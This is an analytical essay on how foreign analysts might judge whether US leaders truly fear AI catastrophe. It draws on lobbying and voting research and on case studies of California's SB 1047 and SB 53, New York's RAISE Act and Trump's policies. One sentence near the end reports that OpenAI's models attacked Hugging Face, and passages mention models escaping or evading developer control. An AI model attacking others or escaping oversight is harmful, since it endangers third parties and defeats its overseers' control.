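The next step is to compare the successive drafts with the letters that companies, campaigners and experts sent, noting when each clause appeared and who had asked for it. The computing threshold is missing from the senator's bill and first appears in the developer's letter. The developer is the likely source, unless it copied the threshold from an older government document that the drafters had also read. The analyst should also record failed requests. If the developer asked for ten changes and got one, it may have shaped that clause but had little influence on the law as a whole.

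A match between a letter and a rule does not prove capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They also give a reason to distrust official acknowledgements, citing a study by Love of 854 federal rules that US agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record they could defend in court. An analyst should therefore look for changes in the binding text and give little weight to acknowledgements.

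A lack of lobbying does not prove independence either. Groll and O'Halloran built a model in which an agency wants regulation of strength *x*, an industry wants none, and the industry can spend effort to weaken whatever the agency proposes. If the legislature leaves the agency enough discretion, regulation ends up with a strength of

*x* − *β*/(2*α*)

or at zero if this is negative. Here *β* is how much each unit of lobbying hurts the agency, and *α* is how costly lobbying is for the industry. The figures below are worked out from the model for *x* = 10 and *α* = 0.5.

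| Harm to the agency from each unit of lobbying (*β*) | Lobbying effort | Final strength of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the agency expects so much trouble that it proposes no regulation, and the industry gets everything it wants without doing anything. An observer who counted letters and meetings would find the least lobbying where the industry had the most influence. The model does not cover developers who want a rule, but they too can get what they want without asking if officials already know what it is.

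The comparison should continue after the leader signs the law. Groll and O'Halloran cite work by You (2017) showing that interest groups keep lobbying while agencies write the detailed rules. This lobbying can turn a strict statute into mild regulation, and a foreign analyst who reads only the statute will miss the change.

The analyst then needs to find out what the leader added or removed, using drafts from before and after the text reached the leader's office, veto threats, and later accounts from staff. Suppose the president's office struck out a clause that let developers postpone the tests for a year, though neither the voters nor the senator had objected to it. Somebody in that office evidently cared about the tests, but it may have been the adviser who did the drafting rather than the president.

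This step can also miss a leader's influence. If the president says in August that any bill must require testing, legislators may write that requirement into the bill, and the president can sign it in November without changing a word. An analyst who compared only the final drafts would conclude that the president had contributed nothing.

We can learn more from what the leader did when nobody was watching or applying pressure, such as appointments to obscure posts, small budget items, secret directives, or questions asked in private briefings. If the president had tripled the budget of a small government testing team before the accident, when no newspaper had heard of it, neither the polls nor the developer's letter could explain the decision. Such a decision comes close to an index in Jervis's sense.

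Evidence of what a leader did in private is scarce, and a foreign government may get it too late to use it. The president may have approved the budget without reading the relevant line. A leader who did nothing in private may still be concerned, because leaders do little about most subjects until somebody presses them. If the story of the budget reaches a friendly journalist just before a summit, the analyst should ask who wanted it known.

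The last step is to look for losses the leader foresaw and accepted, such as a donor who left, a favourite bill traded away, or months of scarce legislative time. Accepting such a loss shows that the leader wanted something badly, but the goal might not have been to lower the risk of catastrophe. The analyst also has to subtract any gains from these losses. The AI industry paid for campaigns in the 2026 elections, for example, but a leader who gives up its money may win more votes by doing so than the money would have brought in.

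In the invented case, an analyst can learn most of the bill's history from dates and drafts, but very little about the president. The analyst would learn more about the president from the budget record than from all the letters together. A foreign analyst will usually have the dates and letters but not the budget record, and so has to rely on general knowledge of how politicians behave.

### Whether politicians follow voters or themselves

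Voters can influence policy by changing what politicians do, or only by choosing who holds office. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) tried to separate the two using US House elections between 1946 and 1995 that one party had barely won. Chance largely decides who wins such a race, but holding the seat gives the winning party an advantage at the next election. If voters constrain politicians, the party with the advantage should be freer to follow its own views, and the weaker party should move towards the centre.

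The study measured voting records using the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action's scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher for more liberal members. It compared 915 cases in which the Democrat had received between 48% and 52% of the vote. Where the Democrat had narrowly won, the district's representative after the *next* election scored 21.2 points higher than where the Democrat had narrowly lost.

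Lee and colleagues then calculated how large this gap would be if candidates ignored their chances of winning and followed their own views. Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts, and a narrow Democratic win raised the party's chance of taking the seat next time by 48 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives about 22.8 points, slightly more than the whole gap, so candidates' adjustments explained none of it. They conclude that voters "merely elect policies".

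The House should be a good place to find politicians adjusting their positions to suit voters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its members face election every two years and, unlike presidents and many governors, have no term limits. Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, repeated Lee and colleagues' analysis with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012, and found the same result.

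However, both studies assume that narrow winners and narrow losers are otherwise alike. *How Do Voters Matter?* (Jones and Walsh, 2016) cites Caughey and Sekhon, who found that Democrats who narrowly won House seats differed from those who narrowly lost in money, experience and incumbency. It also cites a Senate study that used the same method and reached a conflicting result.

Jones and Walsh instead studied what happens when House members suddenly get a new set of voters, as some do when states redraw district boundaries after each ten-yearly census. They compared voting records in the two Congresses before and the two after the redrawings of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. They estimated each district's share of Democrats from census data, so that only the new boundaries could change it. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the representative's voting record moved left by about a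 third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely members' records differ.

About 60% of this shift came from districts electing a different party, roughly 27% from parties choosing different candidates, and roughly 13% from sitting members changing how they voted. The change among sitting members contradicts the finding that voters do not move politicians at all. But new members account for most of the shift, which is consistent with the view that voters matter mostly by choosing politicians.

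Jones and Walsh also considered whether sitting members were responding to how safe their seats were rather than to what their voters wanted. In districts where the new boundaries had changed the proportion of Black residents, members' scores from a civil rights organisation improved as that proportion rose, even after the study took account of the share of Democrats. Members seem to notice what their new voters care about, which fits the idea that a rise in public worry about AI could move a legislator who was not personally worried.

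Senators also appear to put their own views first. *How Do Senators Vote?* (Levitt, 1996) estimates that voters' preferences receive only a quarter of the weight in senators' decisions. The national party line has some influence, and the senator's own ideology has the most. But Levitt could not observe ideology directly and had to infer it from votes. In such data, the influence of a loyal donor who wants the same thing every year could look much like ideology.

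The studies of Congress also have trouble detecting pressure that all members feel. Lee and colleagues compared districts where one party was stronger with districts where it was weaker. If voters of both parties everywhere demanded an AI rule, members in all these districts might give in equally, and the comparison would show no difference. Opinion in the early polls on AI risk looked more like this kind of agreement than like an ordinary dispute between the parties.

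### Organised interests and the public

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens have little or no independent influence on US policy, while economic elites and business groups have a substantial amount. They used Gilens's data on 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens estimated support at different income levels, recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, and checked whether the change took place within four years.

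Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* replied that even when the middle class and the affluent disagreed, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had represented the middle class. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015) answered that ordinary citizens may get what they want only because the affluent want it too, in which case they benefit from the policy but didn't cause it. A popular AI rule poses the same difficulty, since a leader may do what voters want for other reasons.

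The affluent and the middle class rarely disagree. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6% of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the government adopted 37% of the new policies that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle class favoured.

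Gilens had isolated the policies on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 points. In the newest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, Enns (2026) argues that this step produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. Among policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did, greater support among the poor went with a higher chance of adoption, and the same was true among policies that the affluent liked less. Combining the two sets hid the pattern because they had different chances of adoption to begin with.

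Enns thinks the preferences of income groups are too similar in these data to tell which group officials follow, so he compared the public as a whole with interest groups. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of support multiplied the odds that a policy was adopted by about 22 for the public (coefficient 3.11), 11 for business groups (2.37) and 3 for groups with a mass membership (1.11). The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. Enns does not claim that this is the true model, but it gives an analyst no reason to dismiss pressure from either the public or interest groups.

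The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that the political conclusion had changed so much. In an exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), Gelman noted that policies were still more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than others did. Enns replied that nobody has explained this pattern, and that it is hard to call it an advantage when it also makes policies that the affluent strongly oppose more likely to pass. They agreed that the data don't show how much influence the very rich have. The "affluent" in these studies are at the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family earning about $155,000 a year, such as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The studies therefore don't measure the influence of an AI company founder who has a president's private number.

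### What is known about influence on AI policy

US federal agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information, and anyone can send them written comments. Tran and colleagues collected the comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 agencies, including only requests that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. After they removed very short comments, mass campaigns and unusable files, 2,664 comments remained. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

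In comments of the same length, universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often, while businesses mostly cited websites. There was reason to expect the reverse, with businesses swamping officials with technical material, which legal scholars call information capture.

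Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This finding is narrow because the study measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not whether it changed any rule. The study also covered businesses in general, very few of which develop frontier models. And as they acknowledge, industry has large advantages over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A company with access to a minister has little need to supply detailed evidence in a public comment.

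Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Companies may write informally because they leave the legal argument to their association. An analyst comparing drafts with letters should therefore include the associations' letters, because a company's own letter may omit the clause it cares about most.

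The study's findings also complicate the search for independent experts. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for about 55% of all such citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 9 universities and 10 businesses. If a government cites several reports as separate evidence for an AI rule, the analyst should check whether the same group of people wrote them all. That would be a sign of an advocacy coalition, though it would not make the reports wrong.

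The scientific evidence people cite can also differ by party. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and others, which found that only 5% of the papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. If the same is true for AI, a leader's choice of experts may show which coalition the leader listens to, and a change of government could replace the experts along with the policy.

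### New subjects and presidents

The studies of Congress cover thousands of votes on subjects such as taxes, welfare and defence, on which politicians have had years to form opinions and parties have settled positions. A legislator's general ideology is a much poorer guide to a vote on testing AI models, because people on both the left and the right can fear or welcome the technology. Levitt's finding that senators follow their own ideology does not mean that they had any view about losing control of AI before they had a bill to vote on.

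The first people to brief a politician on a new and technical subject probably have unusual influence. Officials who cannot evaluate an AI model themselves have to rely on someone who can, and Groll and O'Halloran expect industry to gain control over rule-making in that situation. Safety researchers, or a legislator who has learned the subject, can gain influence for the same reason. Beliefs that a politician acquires this way can be sincere, but they may change quickly when different advisers arrive.

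Public opinion may also work differently for AI rules. Gilens could include only policies that a polling company had asked about, and few voters have an opinion on how much computing power should bring a model under a law. Voters can push a leader to do something about AI while leaving nearly all of the content to the people who help draft the rule. The evidence that public support matters is therefore more relevant to whether a rule exists than to what it requires.

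None of these studies tests how presidents respond. Researchers can compare hundreds of House members in similar districts, but there is only one president at a time. A president also answers to the whole country, and often has more control over the wording of an executive order than any House member has over a statute. A president in a final term has more room to act on conviction, but the whole public and every large developer can direct their demands at that one person.

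If presidents behaved like the House members that Lee and colleagues studied, the earlier 0.80 probability that an unconcerned leader signs under strong pressure would be much too high. If it were lowered to 0.30, and the figure for a concerned leader stayed at 0.95, a signature would raise the estimate of concern from 30% to 58%, instead of to 34%. The research does not justify lowering it that far, because it measures general voting records rather than single popular bills, and because an unconcerned president gives up very little by signing a mild rule that most voters like. But it is a good reason to doubt any analyst who assumes that politicians always follow the polls.

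The research is a better guide to what happens when the leader changes. In both the House studies and the redistricting study, policy changed mainly because different people took office. A rival government that correctly concludes that a president is concerned about AI should therefore expect to have to assess the next president separately.

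## California and New York: governors between legislators, companies and voters

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill on the same subject. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Since the governor and the author were the same, an analyst can ask what else had changed. Anything that stayed the same cannot explain on its own why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

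### What the two bills required

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have regulated developers of models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a way to shut the model down completely, protection against theft, and a written safety protocol to follow. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the computing thresholds.

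SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "a very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. Developers that pass the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not ban releasing a dangerous model.

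Both bills passed easily. The Senate first approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The final version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0. In September 2025 the bill passed the Assembly by 57 to 7 and the Senate again by 29 to 8, as San Francisco Public Press reported. In both years the number of senators voting no rose while the bill got weaker. The early votes were probably near-unanimous because the bills had attracted little attention, so they are a poor measure of how much senators feared AI.

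### Who lobbied

In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. Meta opposed it, while OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, worried that it could stifle innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. The investor Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece attacking the veto. Supporters included Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic, a large AI developer, gave tentative support to an amended version.

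Wiener had already made concessions. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that he removed a provision letting the attorney general sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened, and dropped a planned oversight division in the state's technology department.

SB 53 had similar supporters and opponents, but the dispute was quieter. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, and three more business associations said they would oppose it unless it was changed further. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so this list may overstate the opposition that remained when Newsom signed the bill.

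### What Newsom said

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

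On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom announced that three academics would help the state design better safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued publicly against the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published safety information, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also found that evidence of models helping novices with weapons, and of models that might escape control, had grown since the veto, and even since the group's March draft.

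Newsom's reasons for signing SB 53 had a different emphasis. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the law built on the experts' report and gave California a chance to offer a "blueprint" beyond its borders while there was no federal framework. He mentioned public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but not catastrophe. Someone who read only the two messages might conclude that Newsom was more worried when he refused to regulate than when he signed SB 53.

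### Was the veto about design?

One explanation is that Newsom was worried about catastrophe but thought SB 1047 was a poor way to prevent it. Some of the dates support this. In September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to analyse how AI might threaten critical infrastructure. When he vetoed the bill, he asked for evidence, and he later signed a law that drew on it.

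However, his main stated objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 too. SB 53 also covers only the largest models and takes no more account of where a company uses them. It is even narrower, because it puts its main duties only on companies with very high revenue. San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for covering too little, he should have found SB 53 less acceptable.

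Some critics doubted the objection from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on the blog thezvi that a more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to be vetoed, and noted that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about SB 1047's "chilling effect". Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. Newsom could have asked for a broader bill if he wanted one. But his request for evidence may still have been sincere, and even if the objection was a bad reason for the veto, he could also have had a better one.

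### Did the companies decide?

Another explanation is that company opposition killed SB 1047, and that SB 53 became acceptable once Wiener softened it. The Assembly committee lists the changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They included dropping compulsory audits, which were to start in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies would have to report a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it led to death or injury.

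Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office took part in the talks that produced these changes, along with technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener later thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", in a statement published in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The changes removed the audits, even though Newsom's own experts had called third-party evaluation a key instrument. Their report did not endorse any bill, so removing the audits did not directly contradict it. But a governor who cared most about verification could have defended the audits, and there is no sign that Newsom did.

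One clause in SB 53 also resembles a request from OpenAI, which wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with its own rules. The clause lets the emergency office accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. This gives OpenAI part of what it wanted, but its letter may not be the reason, since a state official who expected Congress to legislate might well have had the same idea.

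Newsom's long-standing ties to the industry make this explanation plausible. Google's founders attended his wedding, Salesforce's chief executive is godfather to his eldest child, and technology executives, including Conway, gave more than $100,000 each to his campaign against a recall. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but he doesn't sound as if he had a settled conviction.

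But Newsom does not always do what the industry wants. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive" social media feeds for children, which technology trade groups opposed. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that large companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against SB 53, and he signed that too. The companies had won most of the important changes by then, so defying them over the rest was easier than it would have been a year earlier.

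### Ambition, polls and Washington

Voters' views can help explain why Newsom eventually wanted to sign something, but not why he changed his mind between 2024 and 2025, because most voters wanted regulation in both years. Transformer described public support for AI regulation as overwhelming in 2024, and a 2025 survey by the advocacy group TechEquity found that 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws. Californians were more divided about the technology itself. In a 2023 survey that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

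National ambition has the opposite weakness. It can explain any decision, so it hardly helps an analyst predict which one a governor will make. A governor who hopes to be president might veto SB 1047 to keep wealthy donors, and then sign SB 53 to have an achievement to talk about. In January 2026 Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation". But if he had signed SB 1047, commentators could have attributed that to ambition too, as a bid for leadership on a popular subject.

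Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Newsom could present himself as filling a gap. He now had more reason to act, whether he was concerned about AI or wanted the political benefit of a better opponent.

The earlier arithmetic shows why an analyst should count the veto as well as the law. Suppose, for illustration, that a concerned governor would have vetoed SB 1047 with probability 0.40 and then signed SB 53 with probability 0.95, while an unconcerned governor would have done so with probabilities 0.85 and 0.70. An analyst who starts with a 30% probability that the governor is concerned would raise it to about 37% after considering only the signature, but lower it to about 21% after considering both decisions. If a concerned governor would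 have vetoed SB 1047 with probability 0.70 instead, the final figure would be about 32%, close to the starting point.

Choosing between those figures requires facts that nobody has published. Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had asked for individual edits, and the legislature declined to release his correspondence with the industry. The audits seem to have been dropped first, after a committee that deliberates in secret considered the bill. No record shows what the governor's office asked for, or whether Newsom tried to keep any clause that the companies wanted to remove. The softening of the bill explains his signature better than anything else on the public record, but he may still have had some concern and been unwilling to give up much for it.

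### What would have happened without Wiener

SB 1047 would probably not have existed in 2024 without Scott Wiener, who introduced it that February and amended it repeatedly. After it failed, he introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), ten weeks before the governor's experts published their draft report. Two of its main parts, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers, had already been in SB 1047. The report therefore cannot have prompted SB 53, although Wiener revised the bill to follow it. In Kingdon's terms, the report, which the governor himself had commissioned, was Wiener's policy window.

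Wiener also influenced some of the evidence that seems to be about Newsom. The governor announced the expert group together with the veto, so without Wiener's SB 1047 there might have been no group, no report and no signing message that praised it. An analyst who lists these as separate signs of Newsom's interest is partly counting Wiener's influence several times.

However, Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and legislators in Illinois and New York were considering similar ones by early 2025. This looks like an advocacy coalition that would eventually have found another legislator to carry its proposals. Wiener's own contribution was to introduce a bill so early, in the state where most of the leading companies are based, and to introduce a second one after the veto.

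SB 53 is good evidence that Wiener and his allies took catastrophic risk seriously, since they spent two years on it. It is also evidence of what a Democratic legislature would accept after hearing from the companies. It does not establish what Californians or their governor believed about AI, because it owed so much to one senator's persistence.

### New York's rewritten bill

New York's governor has more control over a bill's wording than California's. The governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it, which is called a chapter amendment, and can wait until the end of the year to decide. Governor Kathy Hochul's handling of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is therefore more revealing than Newsom's veto, because he could only accept or reject the bill as written.

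Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and former computer engineer, introduced the RAISE Act, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. It passed in June 2025. In December, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of California's law. After negotiations, she signed the bill on 19 December and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027.

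| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered, besides computing power | Over $100m to train the model | Over $500m annual revenue | Over $100m spent on training | Over $500m annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
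| Must harm have occurred first? | No | Usually | No | Usually |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | 10% and 30% of the cost of training computation | $1m | $10m and $30m | $1m and $3m |

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new state office to oversee developers. They also won a requirement that companies describe in detail how they "handle" risks, where California's law uses the word "approach". But they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a provision on small models trained to copy the abilities of large ones, which was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

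Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That might justify clearer definitions, but it hardly explains cutting the fines by 90%. Consistency with California is a better reason, and a sincere governor could have had it, since companies would find it easier to obey one set of rules than two.

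Gounardes confirmed to San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach, and said he and his colleagues had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) also lists NetChoice, a national trade association, among the groups that urged Hochul to reject the bill.

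People on both sides of the bill helped Hochul raise campaign money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Conway and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC. Sources told The American Prospect that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much as possible from each side. Her spokeswoman said donations had no effect on her decisions.

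Public pressure was almost entirely in favour of the bill. Polls showed 84% of New Yorkers supporting it, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed it. If voters had been the main influence on Hochul, she could have signed it unchanged.

The companies did not simply dictate the new text. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. One source guessed that an attack advertisement against Bores had frightened the governor. No one asked in a published letter for the wholesale replacement that she proposed. We know where the new wording came from, but we don't know who first suggested using it.

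In the earlier illustrative example, the estimate for a leader who was free to choose a strong rule but chose a weak one fell from 30% to 19%. The estimate for Hochul should fall by less, because she had a respectable reason to copy California and gave way on several points. She is still a clearer case than Newsom, because legislators sent her a strong and popular bill and she weakened it.

The two laws should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions in New York's amendment match California's text by about 95%, so companies did not have to win the same concessions again in New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the same basic duties in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. It also observes that the strictest proposals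 failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. An analyst in Beijing who treated each state as separate evidence would therefore mostly be counting copied provisions. Illinois is a partial exception because the bill it approved requires outside evaluation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In October 2025 Bores announced he was running for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent about $8 million against him. Funds that favour regulation, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with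 most of the votes counted.

This does not clearly show that the punishment worked. Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he promised to pursue the same regulation. A fund backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and so is hardly neutral, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. Nobody can say with confidence whether the $8 million spent attacking Bores lost him votes or won him some.

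The spending may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at voters. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that one side was warning legislators not to regulate without the industry, while the other was promising to support those who did. Newsday reported that Bores complained the attacks would deter others.

This changes how strongly a legislator's sponsorship indicates conviction. Leading the Future did not exist when Bores wrote his bill, so he cannot have considered its attacks when deciding whether to act on his convictions. Legislators who sponsor such a bill now know that opponents may spend millions of dollars against them. That risk would make their sponsorship a stronger sign of concern than his, except that sponsoring the bill may also attract even more money in support.

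### Why a governor says little about a president

Neither governor would decide how the United States behaves in an AI race. Governors do not command the armed forces, negotiate with China or receive the intelligence that would shape a president's view of a Chinese project.

Proof that a governor is sincerely concerned about AI would be only weak evidence that the president is too. Suppose the probability that a governor is concerned is 0.35 when the president is concerned and 0.30 when the president isn't, because they hear some of the same experts. The proof would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, and would raise the estimated probability that the president is concerned from 30% to 33%.

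In 2025 the connection may have been weaker still, or even negative, because both governors were Democrats who presented their laws in opposition to a Republican president. Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A foreign government would have been wrong to treat her signature as an American signal of restraint, because she was arguing with the federal government.

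Newsom's record could matter more if he became president, because he would then be a top decision-maker. A rival would know that he had called for protection against catastrophe, refused a strict law, and accepted a mild one after the companies had made it less burdensome. His record would not show what he would do as president if his advisers told him that China was about to overtake the United States, because no governor has to make that choice.

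The laws also exclude the activity that a rival country would worry about most. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York's amendment contains a similar exemption. Even if the governors were sincere when they signed, the definition would not cover the dangers of a lawful crash programme, ordered by a president, to build superintelligence before China did.

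## Washington from 2025 to 2026: presidential choice, campaign money and public opinion

Donald Trump, unlike a governor, would decide how the United States acts in an AI race. His record is harder to interpret than Newsom's or Hochul's because his policies seem contradictory. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order, ending developers' duty to report their safety tests. In September 2026 he signed an agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. The studies of Congress suggest that policy changes mainly when different people take office, but the same president took both of these steps. An analyst abroad has to work out whether his beliefs changed between the two, along with any other circumstances.

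### From repeal to accord

Trump followed the repeal with an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The US federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), the fuller plan that followed in July, mostly directs federal agencies rather than companies. Its main theme is speed, but it also directs agencies to support research on understanding and controlling AI systems and to test the most capable models for national security risks. So even in 2025 the administration did not dismiss every danger from advanced AI.

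The administration also tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision overriding state AI laws from a bill. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) links that defeat to the industry's later campaign spending. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge the state laws. The White House (2026) later proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

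In June 2026, Trump made the first move towards federal oversight of new models by signing an order that invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

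In July, OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Trump rejected the idea two days later. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*).

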